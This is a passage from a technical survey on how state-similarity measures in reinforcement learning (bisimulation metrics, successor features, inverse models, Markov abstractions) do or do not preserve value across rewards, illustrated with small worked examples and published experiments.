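Since d takes as much work to compute as the bisimulation metric, a designer might prefer to use g itself as the similarity. This requires a second assumption, that under any action the next-state distributions of two states are at most K_P times as far apart as the states themselves, with both distances measured by g. Each further step then multiplies the discounted distance by at most γK_P. If K_P is below 1/γ, the series 1 + γK_P + (γK_P)² + … sums to 1/(1 − γK_P), so the optimal value changes by at most L/(1 − γK_P) per unit of g.

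*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound and calls the condition on K_P "relatively strong". At γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γK_P) is 10 if K_P is 1 and 100 if K_P is 1.1, and there is no bound once K_P reaches about 1.11. The condition is meant to exclude close states whose futures diverge. For example, E and C are 0.1 apart but lead in one step to states that are 1 apart, so K_P is 10. Le Lan and colleagues show without such a limit that optimal values inherit weaker forms of continuity from rewards and transitions, but uniform continuity, for example, doesn't provide a constant K that an agent could use in calculations.

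(All this concerns optimal values. The values of another policy can jump between neighbouring states if the policy switches actions there. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the states form a connected space and the actions are discrete, a deterministic policy can vary continuously only by taking the same action everywhere.)

Two video games in the DeepMDP paper show that states can look alike but differ in value, or look different but be equivalent. In Pong, a tiny movement of the paddle can decide whether it meets the ball, and Gelada and colleagues note that without randomness the optimal value would be a step function of the paddle's position. The recursive metric can still separate such states, because a missed ball leads to screens that look different, just as E and C lead to different places. In Asteroids, the rocks change colour at random, which has no effect on play. If g compares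 pixels, it puts equivalent states far apart, and the recursion can't correct this because it only adds to g.

### Learning a space in which values are smooth

DeepMDP addresses this by learning to encode each state as a list of numbers. The encoder is trained to predict the reward and the next state's list, while a penalty keeps these predictions smooth with respect to the straight-line distance between lists. If the predictions were perfect, states with nearby lists would have similar values. Prediction errors add 2(e_R + γK_V e_P)/(1 − γ) to the bound on the difference in action value, where e_R and e_P are the largest errors for the reward and the next list, and K_V limits how fast value changes with distance in the learned model. With γ = 0.9, K_V = 10 and both errors at 0.01, this adds 2, which is a fifth of the range of values if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

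The largest error over all states is impossible to measure in a large world. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second version that uses average errors over the states a policy visits. Its guarantee is weak for any state the policy rarely reaches.

So DeepMDP uses a simple distance, but its encoder learns to arrange the states along it with the help of actual rewards. Training needs these rewards because an encoder that gives every image the same list can predict the next list perfectly, and only the error in predicted reward counts against it. The bisimulation metric collapses in the same way without its reward term. Gelada and colleagues saw signs of this collapse in DonutWorld, a simulated ring-shaped track on which the agent earns reward for running clockwise. Early in training, the encoder stayed close to the uninformative solution for a long time before it recovered the agent's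 position from the images.

In a version with four identical tracks, the encoder merged them almost completely. This is correct when the reward treats all four alike, but an agent that later had to prefer one track could hardly tell which one it was on. The designers had assumed only that the reward is smooth along some arrangement of the states, and training then produced an arrangement for one particular reward.

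Adding the two prediction tasks to a standard agent improved its scores in nearly all of 60 Atari games. Predicting the next list also worked better than predicting or reconstructing the image, both of which force the encoder to keep irrelevant detail. These scores don't test the smoothness assumption, because the agent also learned values directly from each game's rewards.

### Choosing a ground cost

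In methods based on optimal transport, the user chooses the ground cost g. Zhu and colleagues suggest the distance between joint positions for a robot arm, the length of the shortest route for navigation, or the distance between learned features for images. They stress that the ground cost "is a modelling choice, not a numerical detail", because changing it changes which states count as a good match even when the two distributions stay the same.

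Calo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics*, likewise count it among the assumptions of their method, which adjusts a model step by step to minimize its distance from a target process. They tried two very different costs. In the first experiment, the cost was the difference in reward, and the method had to compress 25 states, in five blocks of five identical states, into 5. It found the five blocks. But each block had its own reward, so the cost was zero exactly when a state was paired with the compressed state for its block. The cost already identified the blocks, so the experiment mainly confirms that the optimization works.

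The second experiment used no reward. A learner had to imitate an expert on a chain of five states after seeing only which state followed which. The cost was 0 for equal states and 1 for different ones. With this cost, the proof above covers every state reward whose maximum and minimum differ by at most L. For any such reward, if the learner's process is at distance D from the expert's, their returns differ by at most L · D. This suits imitation because the learner doesn't know which reward the expert was pursuing. Calo and colleagues report that their learner came closer to the expert than two earlier methods, particularly when the expert acted partly at random. They measured closeness by the distance their method minimizes and by the difference in action probabilities. The method stores a number for every pair of transitions, which currently limits it to a few hundred states.

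A different replacement for the reward difference can produce a guarantee unrelated to value. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents, which often behave differently when they start the same conversation twice. Since they had no reward labels, they used a language classifier to compare the actions in two runs. The distance between two actions is 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The discounted sum of these distances, averaged over pairs of runs, measures how inconsistent the agent is.

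Abichandani and colleagues prove that if this average is U, the chance that two runs disagree by a total of δ or more is at most U/δ. When they trained agents to lower U, the variation between runs fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5 percent. Task progress improved in all eight, but the theory doesn't predict this, and Abichandani and colleagues note that an agent can fail consistently. To draw conclusions about value from agreement, one would also have to assume that actions the classifier treats as equivalent earn similar rewards. If the classifier treats two refunds of different amounts as equivalent and the customer cares about the amount, no L is large enough.

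### A fact about the world or a statement of values

Under the definition with g, any two states whose values differ for some reward in the family are a positive distance apart, so the metric satisfies separation for that family. But it fails recoverability, because on the roads with L = 1, the table of distances is the same whether the agent gets 1 for being home, 1 for being lost, or nothing anywhere. Building the table also doesn't require consulting a particular reward.

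The designer does have to supply g and L, which together determine which differences may matter and how much. In a finite world where g is positive between any two different states, a large enough L can cover any reward. g therefore sets the proportions between the allowed differences. If the two roads, E and C, are placed a tenth as far apart as home and being lost, the reward may differ between the roads by at most a tenth of what it may differ between home and being lost.

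One can read this assumption as a general claim about the world. A company that has used warehouse robots for years may have found that placing a parcel a centimetre further left hardly ever changes the value of the result. It can know this without knowing the next task, and the same g and L would work for two robots with opposite goals. The claim could be wrong, and the company could check it against past tasks.

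One can also read the smoothness assumption as a coarse statement of values. A map gives the distance between two points in metres but doesn't show how much a metre matters. If a step leads over a cliff, the difference shows up in the transitions. If it leads across a property line, the physical consequences may be the same on both sides, and only someone who cares about ownership would put the two sides far apart. The problem gets worse when states differ in several respects. A distance that combines position and temperature has to set how many metres count as much as one degree, and the transitions don't determine that.

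The two readings are closer than they look, because the regularity in the warehouse is in what people reward. This regularity is much less specific than a reward function, and a designer can learn it from other tasks well enough to make a reward-free distance useful for the next one. If an agent's goal resembles no earlier task, there is nothing to generalize from, and someone has to choose g by deciding what may matter.

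## Assuming that values are sums of known features or goals to reach

A company with years of warehouse experience may know more than how smoothly rewards vary. It may know what customers pay for, such as parcels delivered, energy saved and damage avoided, and be unsure only of the prices in the next contract. Its designers can then assume that every future reward is a weighted sum of known features:

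r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

Each feature φ is a number that the designer can compute for any state, and the weights w arrive with the task.

### Feature totals as a distance

For a fixed policy, let ψ(s) list the expected discounted totals of the features, starting from s. These totals are the successor features of s, an idea that Di Ventura and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by André Barreto and others. The value of s is the same weighted sum of the totals, V(s) = w · ψ(s), because the expected total of a sum is the sum of the expected totals. If each feature is 1 in a single state and 0 elsewhere, the totals are the discounted visits of the successor measure, as *Predictive representations* (2024) points out.

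Take the straight-line distance between the totals, d(s, t) = ‖ψ(s) − ψ(t)‖. The guarantee has a one-line proof:

|V(s) − V(t)| = |w · (ψ(s) − ψ(t))| ≤ ‖w‖ · d(s, t).

The inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. K is therefore the greatest length that the weights can have. (For optimal values, the designer can again take the largest distance over all policies.)

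In the road example, suppose the only feature is being home, which is 1 in H and 0 elsewhere. The totals are 10 for H, 9 for E and W, and 0 for C and L. The distances equal the differences in value when the agent gets a reward of 1 per step at home, and E and W merge. But the same table also works for an agent that gets 5 per step at home, or one that loses 1 per step there. The designer has assumed that nothing except being home matters, without assuming that being home is good.

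Reward 2 breaks that assumption, since it also pays 1 on road E. No multiple of the home feature can produce this payment, so it lies outside the span of the features, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Any reward splits into a part inside the span and a leftover, and its values split in the same way:

V(s) − V(t) = w · (ψ(s) − ψ(t)) + (U(s) − U(t)),

where U is the value function of the leftover. The distance bounds only the first term. For E and W under reward 2, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so the whole error comes from the leftover. If the leftover reward ranges from a to b, the second term can be as large as (b − a)/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The actual error is only 1 because the agent spends a single step on E.

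The designer can repair this by adding "on road E" as a second feature. E's totals are then (9, 1) and W's are (9, 0), so the two are 1 apart. Reward 2 has weights (1, 1), whose length is about 1.41, so the guaranteed bound on the difference in value is 1.41, while the true difference is 1. The extra feature also loosens the bound under reward 1, where the bound is now 1 but the true difference is 0.

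Comparing the features themselves would wrongly merge E with C, as comparing immediate rewards does. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) shows that the features alone are enough if one step of the dynamics turns each feature into a weighted sum of features already on the list. The home feature does not meet this condition on the roads. The chance of being home after one step is 1 from H, E and W, and no feature on the list has that pattern. If the designer adds the feature "in the group that ends at home", the list meets the condition, and the total for home is the home feature plus 9 times the group feature. States with equal features then have equal totals. The agent only has to fit w to the rewards it observes and doesn't need to learn the totals from experience.

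### Choosing the features

The most direct way to choose features is to use past rewards. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) suggests using the reward functions of some base tasks as the features, which works if weighted sums of them can approximate all the tasks of interest. A designer who has seen only reward 1 would get the home feature this way, and one who has also seen reward 2 could cover road E. The resulting similarity explicitly depends on past rewards, but not on the reward of the next task.

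A poor choice of features can greatly reduce the reward an agent earns. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) compares ordinary successor features with a method that doesn't need rewards to be weighted sums of features. The experimenters varied how well a weighted sum fit the rewards and trained both methods on 300 tasks at each level of fit. The two performed about equally when the average misfit was 0.125, but ordinary successor features earned less than half as much reward as the alternative when it was 1.625.

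Adding features reduces the misfit but can increase other errors. In the 104-state grid world of Di Ventura and colleagues, each feature marked a block of cells, and small enough blocks could represent every reward exactly. One method tested there stores a fixed set of policies, evaluates each under the new weights, and in every state takes the action that looks best under any of them. As the blocks shrank, the error from misfitting the reward vanished, but the error from the limited choice of policies grew because the same few policies had to serve many more possible weightings.

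Without past rewards, the designer needs another objective for the features. An objective that doesn't depend on the totals may select features whose totals are hard to learn, a problem Di Ventura and colleagues call "the curse of φ." Some recent methods learn the features and their totals together. *Proto Successor Measure* (2024) shows how to do this by splitting up a representation of many policies. Di Ventura and colleagues also describe TD-JEPA, a 2026 method that trains the features and a predictor of their discounted totals with one objective.

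These methods do not determine which features are best. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, answers this for rewards that need not be linear combinations of the features. He considers three kinds of random reward: independent random numbers everywhere, a single goal in a random place, and bonuses and penalties scattered at random. None of them favours rewards that vary smoothly. He also requires the agent to stay close to a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data.

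Ollivier has a negative result for the first two kinds of reward. Whichever features the designer picks, the average squared size of the part of the reward they leave out equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of features. (Ollivier states this in terms of Bellman gaps, the amounts by which a value estimate differs from the reward plus the discounted next estimate. For successor features, the gap is exactly the left-out part of the reward.) But the choice of features does affect how much the left-out part changes the values. In the roads example, a single feature can cover home or road E, and either choice leaves four of the five states uncovered. Ignoring a reward of 1 at home can put differences in value off by 10, while ignoring the same reward on road E puts them off by 1.

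Ollivier's own measure is the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the reference policy's average in the same state. The best features are the rewards that produce the largest advantages for their size, and they are the same for all three kinds of random reward. In deterministic environments, they vary slowly over long distances when γ is close to 1. When γ is 0, they capture fine detail, because the agent only has to compare the immediate rewards of its available actions. Forward-backward representations, and an earlier method that looks for features that change little from one step to the next, come close to this optimum but do not reach it in general. This may explain why they did best in earlier tests.

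So the transitions, the discount factor and the reference policy can rank features even if nobody knows which rewards are likely. However, the ranking is by average performance, which guarantees nothing for each individual reward, and it holds only approximately, when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong. It also measures only how useful features are for choosing actions. On the roads, the agent has no choices and every advantage is zero, so the criterion scores covering home and covering road E the same. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the best features, and he notes that the more basic limit remains, since successor features are exact only for rewards in the features' span.

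### Comparing tasks instead of states

A goal is a simple feature that equals 1 in the goal state and 0 elsewhere. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use goals to compare whole tasks, where a task is a pair of a state and a goal. They want an agent to follow instructions given by example. For example, someone shows it a carrot before and after dicing, and it then dices a radish.

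The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its action leads into the goal. The distance between two tasks is the on-policy bisimulation metric, where the agent in each task follows its policy for that task's goal. On the roads, the distance between getting home from E and getting lost from C is 0, because in both tasks the agent reaches its goal in one step and stays there.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues prove that, for any given policy, the values of two tasks differ by at most the distance between the tasks. They treat each pair of a state and a goal as one state of a larger MDP, so the usual guarantee for on-policy bisimulation metrics applies.

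To find a goal in a new scene, the agent also needs a representation of single states, so the method trains two encoders. One encodes pairs of starting and goal states so that the distances between codes match the distances between tasks. The other encodes single states so that the goal's code minus the starting state's code equals the pair's code (adjusted by the code for a goal paired with itself). Adding the carrot task's code to the code for a whole radish should then give roughly the code for a diced radish.

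This arithmetic cannot be exact in general. If it were, subtracting the equations for two states with the same goal would show that the distance between their codes equals the distance between the two tasks. The state codes don't depend on the goal, so the distance between the tasks would have to be the same for every goal. But E and C are 10 apart when the goal is H, and 0 apart when the goal is W, which the agent can't reach from either state. The value bound therefore applies to the pair encoder, and the state encoder can only approximate it.

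Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to move a drawer to a given position or press a button that opens or closes a second drawer. Colours, positions and surrounding objects varied, and some tests had unrelated video playing in the background. The training data were 50,000 transitions from a noisy expert that reached its goal about 80 percent of the time. In the analogy tests, the agent saw an example of the task in a different scene instead of an image of its own goal. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

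| Test | Both encoders | Pair encoder only | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 53.3 | 26.9 | 48.3 |
| Drawer, with video | 44.8 | 26.1 | 28.3 |
| Button and drawer | 44.0 | 35.8 | 52.2 |
| Button and drawer, with video | 32.2 | 25.5 | 22.5 |
| Analogy | 40.3 | – | 28.0 |
| Analogy, with video | 30.3 | – | 14.5 |

The method clearly did best on analogies and on the tests with video. On the plain drawer task, its lead was within the margin of error, and on the plain button-and-drawer task, it did worse than an encoder trained to reconstruct images. The value bound applies to the pair encoder, which did worse in every test where it ran alone. Much of the success therefore came from the state encoder, which the bound does not cover.

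### Is the method reward-agnostic?

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call their method reward-agnostic. They say that if every state can be a goal, the representation is sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. Such a reward is a weighted sum of goals, with a weight αₖ for each state k. They therefore bound the difference in value between two states by the sum, over all goals k, of αₖ times the distance between the states under goal k.

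The set of goals has to include every state that may carry a reward. If H and L are the only goals, E and W merge, and reward 2 lies outside the span, as it did for the home feature. Making road E a goal does not separate them under the current definition, because the reward comes when an action leads into the goal, and no road leads to E. With E as the goal, none of the five states ever earns a reward, so E and W stay at distance 0. Their distance is also 0 for each of the other four goals.

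The bound is still correct if reward 2 is also given on arrival, because the agent then never receives the reward for E and both roads have the same value. It fails if the agent is rewarded for being on E, as it has been so far. Giving the goal reward for the present state fixes this. With E as the goal, E then gets a reward of 1 and W gets 0, and both lead to H, so they are 1 apart. The bound for reward 2 becomes 0 from goal H plus 1 from goal E, which is the true difference.

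The proof also assumes, without stating it, that no weight is negative. A penalty for being lost would have a negative weight, which would make that goal's term in the bound negative. Replacing each weight with its absolute value fixes this.

The other condition is more serious. In the proof, the value of a state is the weighted sum of its values for the separate goals, which is correct only if the agent follows the same policy for all of them. Suppose home and an inn are both permanent. At a fork, going left leads home with probability 0.5, going right leads to the inn with probability 0.5, and otherwise the agent gets lost. A ferry takes the agent home or to the inn with equal chance. For an agent that wants only to get home, the fork and the ferry are equally good, because both give it an even chance and the inn is no better than being lost. The same is true for an agent that wants only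 to reach the inn, so the two states are at distance 0 for both goals. But if the agent gets 1 per step for arriving or staying at either place, the ferry is worth 10 and the fork only 5, although the bound implies that they are equally good.

The claim holds when there is one fixed policy, every state is a goal, and the reward depends on the present state. But for rewards between −1 and 1, the sum over goals is at least the L1 distance between discounted visits, discussed earlier. That distance never merges two states, so the sum doesn't either. E and W are again 2 apart, 1 for goal E and 1 for goal W. The method can merge states only by leaving some goals out, and then it is no longer agnostic about reward, because the choice of goals is an assumption about what the agent may be rewarded for.

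### Why reaching any target is easier than optimizing any reward

An exact forward-backward representation needs a dimension for each state-action pair, but an agent that only has to reach one target at a time can use far fewer dimensions. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier construct a 2n-dimensional example that gives optimal policies for every target in an n-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around.

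The case n = 1 is a ring, such as the twelve hours of a clock. In each step, the agent can move one hour back, stay, or move one hour forward. The backward list B for a target is the pair of coordinates of that hour on the clock face, and the forward list F for a state and action is the pair of coordinates of the hour where the action leads. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two hours, which is larger the closer they are. For an agent at 2 o'clock with a target at 5 o'clock, the scores and the true action values (with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for every step at the target) are:

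| Action | New distance from the target | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to 1 | 4 hours | −0.5 | 5.9 |
| Stay at 2 | 3 hours | 0 | 6.6 |
| Forward to 3 | 2 hours | 0.5 | 7.3 |

The scores rank the actions correctly, which is all the agent needs, even though they are not values. A grid with more directions uses one such clock per direction. For 100 by 100 cells and five actions, this takes 4 numbers, while an exact representation for all rewards needs 50,000.

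Two numbers are enough only because each task has a single target. Suppose the agent gets a reward at both 12 o'clock and 4 o'clock. FB adds the two B vectors, and the sum points to 2 o'clock. The agent walks to 2 and stays there, where it receives neither reward. If the rewards are at 12 and 6, the vectors cancel and every action scores zero. So an agent using the two-number representation can reach either target when it is the only one, but fails at a task as simple as going to the nearer of two.

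Touati and Ollivier also show that, if the agent only has to reach states, B can be any code that gives each target a different label. F can then store the best action for every state and target, by matching the target's label for that action and opposing it for the others. The dimension stays small because F, which may be a large neural network, holds all the policies. They could not show that their training method finds such a solution.

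## Assuming that only what the agent can influence matters

A designer who cannot list the features or goals that will matter can instead keep the differences between states that help to identify the agent's actions. Researchers do this by training an encoder together with an inverse model, a network that infers which action led from one state to the next. The inverse model receives only the encoder's output for the two states, and training adjusts both networks to make its inferences as accurate as possible, without using any reward. The encoder can drop anything that doesn't help to identify the action, which is useful when most of a camera image shows clouds, passers-by and flickering light.

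Suppose the roads have the junction J, where the agent chooses between going home (H) and getting lost (L). An inverse model's encoder must distinguish H from L to infer this choice. But it may merge roads E and C, where the agent has no choice, even though one has value 9 and the other 0 under reward 1. An inverse model alone therefore doesn't guarantee value continuity.

The assumption that only what the agent can influence matters does support a guarantee if we state it more carefully. Suppose each state has two parts, one that the agent influences and one that it doesn't, and that how the first part changes depends only on that part and the action. If the reward also depends only on the first part and the action, the second part doesn't affect the optimal values, so merging all states that differ only in the second part preserves them. This guarantee can fail when the reward also depends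 on the second part.

### Sunshine and umbrellas

Suppose the roads have weather, which is sunny or rainy with equal chance at each step, regardless of the agent's actions and the earlier weather. Every state then has a sunny and a rainy version, and an inverse model may merge the two because the weather does not help predict the action.

In one task, the agent gets reward 1 as before, plus 1 for every step in sunshine. In another, its location doesn't affect the reward, but at every step it decides whether to carry an umbrella. It gets 1 if it carries the umbrella in rain or leaves it behind in sunshine, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the value of each action at the junction, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

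| Task | Action | Value in sunshine | Value in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine bonus | Go home | 14.5 | 13.5 |
| Sunshine bonus | Get lost | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Umbrella | Carry it | 9 | 10 |
| Umbrella | Leave it | 10 | 9 |

With the sunshine bonus, merging the sunny and rainy versions gets every value wrong by up to 1 but changes no choice, since going home is 9 better in any weather. With the umbrella, the optimal value of the state is 10 in both kinds of weather, so merging them doesn't violate separation. But the agent can no longer tell when to carry the umbrella, so any rule it follows is right half the time and earns 5 instead of 10.

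So a merger can preserve the best action without preserving the value, or the reverse. Rakelly and colleagues call a representation with the first property "π*-sufficient", meaning that it merges only states with the same optimal policy. The sunshine merger meets this condition but not their stricter one, Q*-sufficiency, which requires every action to have the same value in both states. They use the stricter condition because a representation may be able to express the optimal policy without allowing an agent to learn it by trial and error.

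*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a general version of the sunshine case. Exogenous variables are variables the agent's actions don't affect. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on exogenous variables and a remainder, any policy that is optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole reward. The sunshine bonus depends only on the weather, which is exogenous, so a designer can delete it. The umbrella reward depends on both the weather and the action, so it belongs to the remainder, and the agent still needs to see the weather.

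The error in value can be much larger than 1 if the weather lasts. If the weather stays the same at each step with probability 0.9, a sunny state is worth about 3.6 more than a rainy one. If it never changes, the difference is 10, as large as the difference between home and being lost under reward 1. The best action at the junction is still to go home.

### Markov state abstractions

Merging states can also damage the model itself. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four states, pictured here as two rooms, each with its own balcony. One action takes the agent out to the balcony or keeps it there, and the other takes it back into the room. If the two balconies are merged, an inverse model still works perfectly, because one action always leads to the balcony and the other to a room. But an agent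 on the merged balcony can't tell which room it will enter unless it remembers where it came from. The merged states are therefore no longer Markov, although most learning algorithms assume they are.

Allen and colleagues call an abstraction (a rule for merging states) Markov if the agent's history adds nothing to what the present merged state reveals about the original state. They prove that two conditions together are enough:

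1. The action is exactly as easy to infer from the merged states as from the original ones.
2. Take how likely a next state is, given the present merged state, and divide it by how likely that state is in general. This ratio must be the same for the next state and for the merged state that contains it.

The balconies fail the second condition because, for an agent in the left room, the left balcony is more likely than usual and the right one is impossible.

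The training objective for the first condition is the inverse model. For the second, a classifier has to distinguish pairs of encoded states that followed one another from pairs that the program shuffled. An encoder that gives every state the same encoding fails at both tasks, so the representation can't collapse as it does when an encoder only has to predict its own next output.

A Markov abstraction may still merge states of different value. Allen and colleagues modify their example so that going out leads to either balcony with equal chance, wherever the agent starts. History then doesn't help tell the balconies apart, and merging them is Markov, although they lead back to different rooms. Suppose the left room gives a reward of 1 per step, the right room gives none, and the agent can stay in either. The left balcony is then worth 9, because the agent can go straight in. The right one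 is worth about 7.4, because the agent does best to go out again for an even chance of reaching the left one. An agent that can't tell the balconies apart has to do the same thing on both.

The classifier objective is stricter than the condition it stands in for, because it penalizes the loss of any difference that helps to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, whereas the theorem requires the ratios to match only on average over the merged states. Allen and colleagues prove that, if training succeeds completely, two merged states have the same next-state probabilities under every action. Their optimal values under any reward that depends on the state can then differ only by the difference in immediate reward, at most 2 if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

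The theorem allows an abstraction to drop the weather even if rain tends to last, because the history of the merged states contains no information about it. But when rain tends to last, the classifier does better if the encoding includes the weather, so the encoder can drop the weather only if it is unpredictable.

In their first experiment, Allen and colleagues used a grid of 36 cells that the agent saw as noisy images. They trained encoders on random exploration without rewards, then gave the agent a goal to reach. Over 300 runs, agents with the Markov encoder learned as fast as agents that knew their true position. An encoder trained with the inverse model alone did equally well, so this test doesn't show that the second objective is needed. Nothing in the grid except the agent's position mattered, and the agent controlled that. (Predicting whole images worked as well, but took ten times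 as much training.)

They also trained agents on six simulated control tasks with camera input, where the agents received rewards only after an initial phase. Compared with the same algorithm without the Markov objectives, the agents learned faster on four tasks and slower on one, usually with the same final performance.

In another test, which bears more directly on similarity, Allen and colleagues gave one agent its true grid coordinates and another the same coordinates with the cells relabelled. Both representations are Markov and contain the same information, but the second agent learned much more slowly because neighbouring cells no longer had similar coordinates. In the camera tasks, they therefore added a penalty for placing successive states far apart, which is a smoothness assumption of the kind discussed earlier.

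### Which objectives are enough for control

Rakelly and colleagues analysed three objectives based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They assumed data from every state and perfect training.

| Objective | What the representation must predict | Sufficient for every state reward? | What it may drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | The next state, from the present state and action | Yes | Noise that is independent at every step |
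| State-only | A later state, from the present state alone | No | Anything that the next action will override |
| Inverse | The action, from the states before and after it | No | Anything that the agent can't affect |

The counterexample for the inverse objective merges two states in which opposite actions lead to the reward. Each pair of successive states still identifies the action, so the objective is fully satisfied, but planning with the merged states yields half the optimal return. Adding the immediate reward to the objective does not fix this, because the two states can have the same immediate reward.

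The proof for the forward objective starts from a representation that, together with the action, is as informative about the next state as the original state was. Such a representation is equally informative about everything that follows, including the total reward, so any two states it merges must have the same expected future reward for every action.

This is consistent with the earlier result that, for any two states, some bounded reward distinguishes them, because the proof by Rakelly and colleagues counts rewards only from the next state on. The present state's reward is the same whatever the agent does, so ignoring it can't affect the agent's choice, but it does change the state's value. In the sunshine task, the forward objective can merge sunny and rainy states whose values differ by 1.

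They also note an exception, of which the umbrella task is an example. If the reward depends on both the action and something that changes unpredictably at every step, the forward objective may drop that changing factor, even though the agent needs to see it. The exception depends on how the designer defines the states. If the next state records whether the agent got wet, the weather and the umbrella together predict it, so the forward objective has to keep the weather. The inverse model has to keep it too, because an agent that is dry after rain must have carried an umbrella.

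Rakelly and colleagues tested these results on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent with rewards. The agent controls the paddle and not the fruit. When they tried to recover the fruit's position from the representation, the error was 0.37 for the inverse objective and 0.1 for the forward one. With randomly coloured circles in the background, the errors were 0.47 and 0.14. Agents using the inverse representation learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and the state-only representation lost track of the gripper almost completely. (Their example outside the laboratory is a self-driving car, which has no influence on the traffic light and might learn to ignore it.)

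Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents to reproduce the optimal action values directly. The average error was about the same for sufficient and insufficient representations, but agents with insufficient ones played much worse. They suspect that small errors in a few states can greatly change behaviour. A low average error in value is therefore weak evidence that an agent will choose well.

### Rain that nobody can predict

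*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) turns the umbrella task into an experiment. The agent sees a small grey image with a moving pattern and, in one corner, a patch that is either on or off. The patch changes at random and the agent can't affect it, but it gets a reward only if its action matches the patch. Pendharkar trained encoders with several objectives and checked whether a simple classifier could tell from their output if the patch was on, which guessing would get right half the time.

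Four objectives without reward, including an inverse model trained on random actions, scored 0.51 or 0.52. Enlarging the representation to 1,024 numbers barely helped the basic predictive encoder, which scored 0.56. An encoder trained to reconstruct the whole image scored 1.00, as did one that also learned from rewards. Rewards for 2 percent of the steps raised the score to 0.77, and rewards for 5 percent were enough for a perfect score.

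This confirms that an encoder can lose a plainly visible fact that determines the right action. It is less clear that the agent's lack of control caused the loss. In the full results, two of the predictive objectives scored no better when the agent did control the patch, so they seem to have learned only the moving pattern. The images were also tiny and artificial, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often the failure occurs elsewhere.

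The inverse model kept the patch perfectly when the training data came from an agent that usually chose the right action, because the patch then helped to predict the action. The training still used no reward, but reward had guided the agent that produced the data. Rakelly and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained the inverse model on data from an optimal player of the fruit game. The likely reason is that the paddle's movement already reveals the action, so the fruit adds no information. In Pendharkar's task, the action is not visible in the image.

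### Separating influence from relevance

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) uses the same division without assuming that the uncontrollable part is irrelevant. It lets the reward depend on the whole state. Its examples include a trader who can't move the share price and a reservoir operator who can't control the rainfall. Neither can ignore these things, because the right action depends on them.

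Maran and colleagues find what the agent can't influence useful for a different reason, because the agent doesn't have to explore it. Prices change whatever the trader does, so the trader can learn how they behave by watching. They assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the controllable part. It can then use one observed price change to update its estimates for every holding and every trade at once. Their trading simulation has 101 possible holdings and 101 actions, so the main term in their bound on the reward lost during learning is smaller than the usual one by a factor of √(101 × 101) = 101.

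They also simulated a taxi in a city with three places where traffic may block it. The taxi is rewarded for deliveries and can't influence the traffic, but the traffic still matters because it determines whether a move succeeds. A taxi that ignored it would deliver fewer passengers. Their agent learned the best routes within a few rounds, while a standard method needed thousands. The agent was given the reward function in advance.

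Methods that find the controllable variables automatically do not use reward in this way. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) recovers from images the variables that an agent can control independently, and acknowledges that some relevant variables may not be controllable. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) tests which measurements respond to the agent's actions. The experimenters examined partial control using measurements that combined random variation with a small effect of the actions. The test detected none of these measurements when the actions had no effect, and all of them once the actions accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Influence is therefore a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how much is enough for a variable to count as controllable.

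### Caring about what one cannot change

The assumption is false as a claim about what people value. People care whether a friend in a distant hospital recovers, or whether a species survives, even when they can do nothing about either. A defender can reply that these concerns, like the sunshine bonus, affect how good the world is but not which action is best, and that an agent only has to choose actions.

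The reply works as long as the concern doesn't affect any decision. It fails if the friend's condition determines whether to book a flight, which has the same structure as the umbrella case. It also assumes that the agent's abilities stay the same. Suppose the agent on the roads finds a lever that makes the weather permanently sunny. In the sunshine task, pulling it is worth 4.5 more than never pulling it, because from the next step on the agent gets the bonus every time instead of half the time. An agent that merges sunny and rainy states would see no difference between pulling the lever and leaving it.

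The designer could retrain the inverse model with the lever in place. The representation would then include the weather again, because the weather now helps to show whether the agent pulled the lever. But the agent learned its earlier values for the merged states, so those values don't reflect that sunshine is good. The agent would need new information about reward just when it had gained a new power. Retraining also adds everything else that the agent has learned to move, such as pebbles that a robot can kick, whether or not anyone cares about it.

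The threshold raises a similar problem for an agent whose abilities don't change. One driver's exhaust affects the climate far too little for a test like the one above to detect, so a representation built on that test would leave the climate out. People disagree about whether such a small effect should count in the driver's decisions, and measuring it more precisely would not settle that moral question.

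## Assuming that values depend on redundantly recorded facts

A designer who doesn't want to confine value to what the agent can influence could instead keep the facts that separate parts of the world each record. For example, a friend's recovery in a distant hospital shows up in the medical file, in the friend's voice on the telephone and in what the neighbours report, even if the agent can't influence the recovery. John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that such facts carry over between models with different hidden variables, so the assumption that values depend on them bears directly on ontological crises.

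### Two models of the same observations

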